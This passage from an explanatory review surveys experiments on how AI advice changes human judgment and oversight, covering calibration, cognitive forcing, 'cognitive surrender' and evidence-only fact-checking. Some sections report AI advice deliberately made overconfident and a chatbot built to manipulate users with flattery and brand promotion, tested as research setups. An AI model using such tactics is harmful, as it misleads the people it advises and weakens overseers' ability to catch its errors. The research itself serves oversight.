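Moving towards an AI's number is not necessarily a bias. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that many anchors are sensible places to start. Someone bidding on a four-bedroom house can reasonably begin with the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. An AI's estimate is often a sensible starting point too, and if it is better than the person's own, most people probably move too little towards it.

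### Overconfident advice

If people give good advice too little weight, exaggerating it might correct the mistake. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants dated paintings to an artistic period, matched photographs to cities, spotted sarcasm in online comments and guessed people's income levels from census data. They marked an answer on a sliding scale from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of people who had done the task earlier. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, and participants knew it was right about 80% of the time.

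People adjusted their answers only about half the time. Their accuracy rose from 64–73%, depending on the task, to 74–77%, so on every task they would have done better by copying the advice. The researchers used these data to train a model that predicted when people would adjust their answers and by how much. They then searched for the way of restating the AI's confidence that the model predicted would make people most accurate. The restatement could change how confident the advice appeared but not which answer it favoured. The best version presented even weak recommendations with fairly high confidence, because people tended to ignore advice that sounded unsure.

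The researchers then recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account from the university's AI institute, the exaggeration improved accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. In a further test in Britain, it added 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. The American and British results together are unlikely to be due to chance.

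In the formula, exaggeration raises *w* and leaves the direction of the advice unchanged, so it helps only people who would otherwise give the advice too little weight. The advice in these experiments was usually better than the participants' own answers. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, exaggeration added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 at 75%. Exaggeration would probably do harm if the adviser were worse than the person.

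Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive. The researchers' model predicts that people are most likely to change their answers after advice that is confident and wrong. The main results combine questions where the advice was right with those where it was wrong, so they support the weak claim, that people do better on average, but not the strong one. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can mislead users in these experiments and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They also didn't test whether people would learn to discount the exaggeration with experience.

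The overcautious classifier that improved novices' calibration was distorted in the opposite direction. Those novices were too sure of their own judgments, whereas the participants here gave too little weight to someone else's. A distortion that corrects one of these mistakes could easily worsen the other.

### Advice biased against the person's own bias

A more direct correction is to give people advice with the opposite bias, which makes *C* negative. Suppose someone's estimates are 10 units too high on average. If they weight the advice equally with their own view, advice that is 10 units too low cancels their bias. If they give the advice a weight of 0.3, it has to be about 23 units too low. The same advice, given the same weight, would leave an unbiased person 7 units too low, so whoever sets the advice's bias has to know the person's bias and the weight they give advice.

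*Effective but untrustworthy* (Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, 2025) tested the idea on 512 people in Japan. Participants saw grids of dark and light tiles, presented as images of a patient's cells. The patient had a disease if more than half of the grid was dark, and participants judged whether it was. Most people diagnosed the disease slightly too often, switching from "negative" to "positive" before the dark tiles reached 50%. Participants judged 82 images alone and then judged them again with verdicts from an AI. Depending on the group, the AI switched to "positive" at 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% or 60% dark.

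An AI with the same bias as the participants made them less accurate. In the group whose AI switched at 40%, accuracy on the difficult images fell from about 65% to 51%. An AI with the opposite bias, which switched at 55%, brought people's own switching point to 49.4%, almost exactly where it should have been, compared with 48.0% for the accurate AI. But these people were no more accurate than those with the accurate AI. They got 73.8% of the difficult images right, compared with 75.7%, and the figure fell to 70.2% with an AI that switched at 60%.

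The accuracy figures also make opposite bias look better than same-direction bias for a reason unrelated to cancellation. The researchers classed images as difficult if they were 43% to 53% dark, and most of these are negative, so an AI that leans towards "negative" is right on about 73% of them, while one that leans equally far towards "positive" is right on about 55%. The switching points are better evidence of cancellation because the researchers estimated them from all 82 images.

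The accurate AI was right about every image, so its users could have scored perfectly by copying it. They still got about a quarter of the difficult images wrong. Helping people recognize that they should give an accurate assistant's advice more weight could have improved their judgments far more than choosing the right bias for the assistant.

People are also unlikely to choose an AI whose bias would help them. In all four groups with a biased AI, participants trusted it more if their own bias ran in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Shirasuna and colleagues could choose an opposing bias because they knew the right answer for every image and could measure which way people erred. An overseer checking work that nobody has verified usually doesn't know the direction of their own errors, and a misleading assistant could push their judgment further in that direction.

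## Whether advice makes people think again or stop thinking

Flawed advice might also help by leading people to look at a question again and catch their own error, especially when they disagree with the advice. This doesn't depend on averaging or on what the adviser knows, so wrong advice could help even on yes-or-no questions. But a ready answer also gives people a reason not to think about the question. In experiments with AI, people have more often adopted wrong answers than used them to catch their own mistakes.

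### The reflection hypothesis

The reflection hypothesis is that advice improves judgment because it makes people think again, so what the advice says matters little. If this is right, people with an AI should do better than unaided people by about the same amount whether or not the AI's answer is correct. In the net-gain formula, *L* would be negative and about the same size as *G*. The strong claim would then hold, and an overseer could benefit from an assistant without worrying much about its accuracy.

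A simple comparison between people with and without advice can't test the hypothesis, because advice brings a second look, extra time and new information all at once. Separating them takes further controls:

- **A second look without advice.** The control group also answers twice but sees nothing in between, so any gain it makes comes from the second look.
- **Equal time.** The control group spends as long on each question as the people with advice, since the extra time might help by itself.
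- **Empty explanations.** Some people get an explanation that only restates the AI's answer in other words. If explanations work by making people think, an empty one should help nearly as much as a real one.

Researchers can also randomize whether the AI answers each question correctly. If the reflection hypothesis is right, people will do better with the AI's advice than without it, even when the advice is wrong.

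### What a second look is worth

A second look can help without any advice, but usually not by much. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants were then asked to guess again, immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. But the second guesses were less accurate than the first, so people who replaced their first answer would have done worse.

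Herzog and Hertwig found that second guesses helped more when students were told how to make them. In a method they call dialectical bootstrapping, students had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then give a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates reduced these students' error by about 4%, compared with 0.3% for students who just answered again.

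*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) also found that the kind of second look matters. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence for and against its deterrent effect. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible, but they still thought the evidence for their own side was better and ended up with more extreme views. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side, which removed both effects.

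Wrong advice might help in the same way if it made people consider why their own answer could be wrong. However, experiments suggest that the content of advice matters more than the prompt to reconsider. Yaniv's invented advice also gave people a chance to reconsider their answers, but their errors barely changed.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of what a second look does without AI advice, in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions, stated how likely they were to be right, and could then revise both their answer and their confidence. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw both the answer and the model's confidence in it, and a control group saw neither. The advice raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. The second look can't explain this gain, because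 the control group had one too.

The gain also depended on how good the advice was. Answers the models gave with 80% to 90% confidence didn't make people more accurate. These answers were much less reliable than the rest, since a 10% drop in GPT-4o's or o1's confidence went with a drop of about 25% in its accuracy. If advice worked mainly by prompting thought, the less reliable answers should have helped too.

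### Cognitive forcing

People may not think much about advice unless something makes them. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors reconsider a first impression, and psychologists call such procedures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in three ways:

- **Answer first.** People answer alone, then see the AI's suggestion and explanation and can change their answer.
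- **Wait.** A message that the AI is processing the image stays on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appears. People may form their own view in the meantime and check the suggestion against it.
- **Ask for advice.** The suggestion stays hidden unless people click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then replaced it with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the questions. When it was wrong, it always missed the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the picture.

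The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. "Immediate advice" combines two ordinary displays. Both showed explanations, and one also showed when the AI was uncertain. The last row is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was right three-quarters of the time.

| Questions | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
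| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Immediate advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 points on the questions the AI got wrong. Cognitive forcing reduced this loss to 22 points, but it also seems to have reduced the gain on questions the AI got right, from about 32 points to 27. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, overall accuracy stayed about the same. Cognitive forcing would be more useful with a less accurate AI. By the break-even formula, immediate advice improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than 56% of the time, compared with 45% for advice with cognitive forcing.

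The results don't support the strong claim. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse than the unaided group on the questions the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, which is surprising because in one of them people answered before seeing the AI's advice. These people started in the same position as the unaided group, so about half were presumably right before they saw the AI's mistake, and many seem to have then given up a correct answer.

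Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one expert who expects professionals in fields such as medicine to accept the extra effort, but thinks users of consumer products will usually abandon a system that demands it.

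Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among those high in this trait. Among those low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Cognitive forcing therefore helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but may have helped the low group less in finding a good replacement.

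### Questions and prompts

Another way to make people think is to ask them questions instead of telling them the answer. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive topics were logically valid. Some got an AI's explanation of what was wrong with a statement, while others got the same information as a question. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed arguments than those who got explanations or no help. The AI was always right, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions protect people from incorrect advice. A question based on wrong information can also steer people towards a mistake.

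Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on a task closer to current uses of AI. Their 214 participants used an AI for writing tasks, such as a report based on many product reviews, and received a draft and the AI's step-by-step plan. Before reviewing the draft, participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, work out what would happen if one of its steps changed, or do both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which prompt worked.

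Cognitive forcing has also failed outright. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with a biased AI. Three forcing procedures did not reduce the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Changing the wording of the advice did work in an earlier experiment on similar decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, whose decisions showed no bias without AI. They called the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged features of the case.

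Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing protects people from manipulation. They built a tool that checks a person's conversation with a chatbot for tactics such as flattery and promotion of particular brands. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics. People followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without the tool, and 53.7% when they got a warning at the moment of manipulation. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other figures. Each group had only about 30 people, so it is unclear whether the extra step made the warning less effective or made no difference.

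The results probably differ because of what people can find when they think again. In the meal experiment, the picture contained evidence of the AI's mistake. An assessment of violence risk may contain nothing that clearly shows the AI is wrong, so more thought is less likely to help.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to a hard question is to decline to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to do this. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered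 incorrectly almost every time.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI but only 6% when they could ask the model. In a replication that used the model's saved wrong answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%. The other experiments also measured accuracy, and some participants in them gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and kept the same amount if they declined. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

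| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI led people to give wrong answers even to questions they would have gotten right. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. About 20 points of this increase replaced answers that would have been right, and the other 34 replaced "I don't know".

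Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Most people have found that chatbots answer factual questions correctly, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got all but the hardest of these six questions right. Someone who expects an AI to be right has good reason to stop saying "I don't know". The experiments show that people didn't recognize the wrong answers and sometimes preferred them to their own correct ones. They don't show whether people would become equally unwilling to say "I don't know" with a model that was usually right, or with one they knew to be unreliable.

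### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still doing the reasoning.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the researchers randomly chose whether it gave the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification either way.

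The first experiment directly tested the reflection hypothesis, which clearly failed. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those who could use it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The rate at which people follow wrong answers overstates the harm, because unaided people already missed 54% of the problems, often presumably by giving the same tempting answer as the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, while correct advice raised it by 25 points. By the break-even formula, the chatbot had to be right only about 36% of the time to leave people no worse off on average. It was right about half the time, and people's overall accuracy rose by about 5 points. The experiment therefore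 fits the weak claim, though it contradicts the strong one.

It is also hard to tell from an answer whether someone has stopped thinking. Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave count 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a wrong chatbot as cognitive surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer. Some of these people may have checked the reasoning and found it convincing, especially since the wrong answer was the one most people find tempting anyway. The result is the same for an overseer either way, but the remedies differ. Making people pause may help those who didn't check, while those who checked and were still fooled need better evidence or more skill.

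### Confidence rises more than accuracy

Advice makes people more confident even when it makes them less accurate. In the second experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI and with no money at stake reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, their confidence was 75.9, but they were right only 10% of the time. The 29.6 average includes people who declined to answer, but even if all of them had reported zero confidence, the average for the remaining answers would have been only about 36, far below the 75.9 with AI.

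Confidence also rises too much when advice helps. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised confidence by 11.7 points, about twice as much as it raised accuracy. In their third experiment, which measured confidence after each answer, confidence did not differ significantly between problems the chatbot got right and those it got wrong.

Sun and colleagues' participants initially overestimated their accuracy by only about 4 points. Seeing a model's answer added another 4.2 points of overconfidence. Seeing its confidence as well added 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy. All the models were overconfident, and people didn't adjust for this enough. The overcautious classifier, by contrast, improved novices' calibration.

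This matters for oversight because overseers use their own doubts to decide what to check again or refer to someone else. If advice makes them feel just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right, they will probably refer fewer of the cases that need another look.

### When people think again

People seem more likely to keep their own judgment if they form it before they see the advice, though this protection is weak. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing an AI's recommendation. But their own answer-first group still did poorly when the AI was wrong, and participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment became much more overconfident even though they had all answered first. Answering first may also make people defend a bad answer. In Ming's pilot, the nine forecasters who used a model to check a guess they had already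 made did worse than everyone else, although nine people are too few to prove much.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that in five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that shows the route through a maze is easy to check, but checking a long argument about a legal question may take as much work as answering the question.

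Time pressure makes it harder for people to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per problem. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3% compared with 74.6%). But in the pooled data from all three experiments, people under time pressure who consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the limit. In another 13.8% of cases, they rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one.

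Financial incentives reduce the harm but don't remove it. In the third experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, putting money at stake reduced how often people asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six. It also raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%, still below the 27% among people without it. At these rates, people would have lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without. The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of incentives on saying "I don't know", but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

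In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. But the incentives and feedback also made people much better at solving the problems alone.

| Group | Unaided | AI right | AI wrong | Gain where AI is right | Loss where AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
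|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 | 31% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 | 53% |

Relative to their unaided accuracy, the motivated people lost 7 points more from wrong advice than the control group did, though this difference could be due to chance because unaided accuracy was measured on only one problem per person. They also gained less from correct advice, so a chatbot that was right half the time no longer helped them on average. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes the goal as an AI that helps people when it is right and does no harm when it is wrong. Incentives and feedback made people more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but didn't achieve that goal. Overseers also rarely get this kind of feedback, because someone would already need to know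 the right answers.

The effect of advice may depend most on whether people already have a view of their own. In Sun and colleagues' study, people with above-average confidence in their first answer hardly reacted to the AI, and their accuracy and overconfidence didn't change. Among less confident people, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when they saw the model's answer and by 11.9 points when they also saw its confidence, but overconfidence rose too, by 7.0 and 14.1 points respectively.

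Less confident people gained partly because the models tended to be unsure about different questions than they were. The correlation between human and model confidence was only 0.08, and when people didn't know an answer, the model was about as reliable as usual. An overseer can't count on this, because the assistant may be most likely to be wrong on the outputs that are hardest to judge.

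## Splitting the problem and supplying evidence

An assistant that gives a wrong answer may still have split the question sensibly or found the right evidence, and people can use those parts without accepting the answer. In one large study, quoted evidence helped inexperienced fact-checkers even though the assistant that supplied it was often wrong. But more experienced fact-checkers gained nothing from it, and in another study AI-written lists of what to check didn't help either.

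### A wrong total with useful parts

Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones that people can answer or check separately. In an invented example, someone has to estimate how many loaves of bread the households in a city of 2 million people buy each year. The true answer is 40 million, and the person's own guess is 2 million. An assistant suggests 9.6 million and shows its steps:

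- 2 million people, at 2.5 per household, make 800,000 households.
- Each household buys about one loaf a week.
- 800,000 × 1 × 12 = 9.6 million loaves a year.

Both numbers are far too low, so averaging them won't get the person close to 40 million. But someone who reads the steps may notice that the assistant multiplied a weekly figure by the number of months. Multiplying by 52 weeks instead gives 41.6 million, which is only 4% too high.

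The strong claim holds here because anyone can check the mistaken step without knowing how much bread a city buys. If the assistant had used the right number of weeks but badly misjudged how often households buy bread, a person with no idea of the right figure would have kept the mistake.

### When splitting an estimate helps

Psychologists studied decomposition in human estimates long before people could get it from an AI. According to *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), decomposition should work best when the total is hard to estimate directly, the parts are easier to estimate, and errors in the parts don't tend to run in the same direction. The last condition matters because errors compound when the parts are multiplied. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product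 is only 4% too low.

MacGregor and Armstrong tested this on 280 people and ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly. Others estimated factors that the researchers had chosen, which multiply to give the quantity. The table shows how many times too high or too low the typical estimate was, so 1 is perfect. Quantities are for the United States unless noted otherwise.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates by parts |
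|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
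| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six very large numbers, although the gains for shoes and pants could be due to chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four smaller numbers. The worst case was immigration from Argentina, where people disagreed about the parts as widely as about the total. One of those parts was the US population, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two.

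The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments. In one, splitting reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 for six very large and uncertain quantities. For five smaller quantities that people largely agreed on, it raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

Splitting a problem therefore seems to help most when people don't know the answer's order of magnitude, which is also when the biased forecasting assistant helped most. An AI could prevent some of the failures by supplying facts such as the population. Splitting also made people slightly less confident, whereas AI advice usually makes them more confident. People who split the problem thought 33% of their estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 39% for those who estimated directly. Both groups were far too confident, since only 9% and 11% of their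 estimates, respectively, were that close.

### Evidence without a verdict

Fact-checking also splits naturally into parts. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an assistant that divides each sentence into factual claims and judges each claim using quotations from web searches. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the search results, so the assistant can't invent one, although it can choose one that is irrelevant or untrustworthy.

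The researchers tested the assistant on 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view counted as correct. The assistant ran up to 50 times on each sentence, and the share of valid runs that agreed on a verdict served as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided raters recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it judged only 60.5% correctly.

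Jain and colleagues compared different kinds of help on these 280 sentences because people had the most to add there. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned everyone who had help that it could be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings for three of the groups.

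| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The paper gives two figures for unaided accuracy on all 280 sentences, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in its appendix. Only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. Evidence raises accuracy by 6 points from that baseline, or by 4 from the higher one.

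Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. When reasoning and verdicts were added, raters relied too much on the assistant and lost most of the benefit. Showing the assistant's confidence didn't solve the problem, since raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

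Two other displays did no detectable harm when the assistant was wrong and didn't help when it was right. Raters who saw search results without selected quotations were right 68.7% of the time overall, and those who saw the opposing outputs were right 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored this help. The opposing outputs were also twice as long as anything the other groups read.

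The selection of quotations probably helped by sparing raters the work of finding the relevant lines in a long set of search results. Every form of help made raters spend longer on each sentence, but the extra time is unlikely to explain the benefit of the quotations, because the group that saw search results alone took the longest and did hardly better than unaided raters.

It is less clear why the evidence did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the assistant's final verdict, not by whether its evidence was sound, so these raters may often have seen good evidence. The 64.0% in the table therefore doesn't show that they could resist misleading evidence. To test that, researchers would have to sort the sentences by the quality of the quotations.

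In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Raters shown evidence scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. The accuracy of individual unaided ratings on the 280 hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, about what the pool had achieved with evidence the first time. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy to 70.0%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

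The quotations may have given inexperienced raters evidence that practised raters could find themselves. If so, this kind of help could still be useful for people new to a task, or for tasks where searching stays hard even with practice. But an experiment with beginners could easily overstate how much it would help an experienced overseer.

Practice also complicates the study's main result about combining people and AI. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and used human ratings for the other 280 sentences, a method called routing. For those 280, they took the majority vote of several raters, which is usually more accurate than a single rating. The table shows the combined system's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences.

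| Who judged the 280 hard sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The assistant (no routing) | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, a later round | 91.3% |
| Practised unaided raters, final wave | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with evidence, final wave | 90.5% |

Much of the apparent 2-point gain from evidence, to 91.3%, could have come from experience, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. They had opened that round to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters probably had more practice than the first unaided group. When both groups were practised, evidence added only 0.2 points.

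Routing itself beat the assistant alone in every row. However, the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so routing might do slightly worse on new ones.

### Explanations without recommendations

People who get information without a verdict have to use it to reach their own, which may make them think about it more carefully. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. A simulated AI gave a relevant fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, either with or without a recommended answer.

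Each fact was relevant to three questions. People answered the first before getting any help, the second with help, and the third afterwards without help. The researchers scored improvement on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means reaching a perfect score, whatever the starting score.

The 251 people who saw both the fact and a recommendation improved by 0.34 while they had the help, compared with 0.17 on questions where they had no help and only found out afterwards whether they were right. But they learned no more from it, improving on the third question by 0.21 with the AI's help and 0.19 without, a difference that could be chance. Another 268 people, who answered first and then saw the fact and the recommendation, didn't learn more either.

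In the third experiment, 221 people saw only the fact. They improved by 0.42 while they had help, compared with 0.16 without it. On the later question, they improved by 0.34, compared with 0.14. A second group showed the same pattern. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the facts (0.39) than those who enjoy it less (0.26).

Learning matters for oversight, since practised raters in the Google DeepMind study did as well alone as beginners did with evidence. But the simulated AI in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments was always right, so the experiments don't show what happens when an explanation is wrong. Someone who has to work out an answer from a false fact may remember it as well as they would a true one. Gajos and Mamykina say this needs further research.

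People also say they find evidence useful. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each check eight claims using a language model's prediction and two source documents, which they could open on the same page. Participants had to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the model was right, but used them less when they also had an explanation from the model. Participants who trusted the model more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

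If that pattern holds for overseers, the people most likely to accept a wrong answer are also the least likely to look at the evidence against it. Where the evidence appears probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI linked to its sources on other sites, and people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

### Lists of what to check

An assistant can also tell people what to look up and leave the searching to them. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their second study, which gave people far more time than most experiments on AI advice. They paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on medicine, law and Lojban, like those in their first study. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right, then saw an answer from GPT-4 with a supporting argument. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right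 most of the time but not always; the actual rate was 75%. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online before giving a final estimate.

Half the participants also got a list of about six things to check, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by priority. For example, for a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, the first two items were the exact meaning of the word GPT-4 had chosen and then that of the alternative.

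The lists didn't help. People who had them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people who saw only GPT-4's answer, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Another ten people researched the questions without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, but two others scored below 60%. The researchers recruited these ten separately, so the comparison is only suggestive.

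In the first wave of 67 people, accuracy was significantly lower with lists (72%) than without (74%). In the second wave of 39 people, the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and let people stop once they had reached a conclusion. Accuracy was then 75% with lists and 74% without. The payment may have prevented the harm, but the second wave was also too small to reliably detect an effect of that size.

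Part of the problem was the quality of the lists. Experts thought only about 40% of the items would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, they judged that at least one item would help, so the lists did usually contain something useful. But the participants couldn't tell which items would help, and may have spent much of their 20 minutes on the others.

The lists also made people move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong. After doing their research, people with and without the lists became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence rose more for the right ones.

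Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. People who had seen the answer may have become surer of it whenever they found support for any of its claims. Some wrong answers may also have been hard to disprove, since a source that misled GPT-4 could mislead a non-expert who read it.

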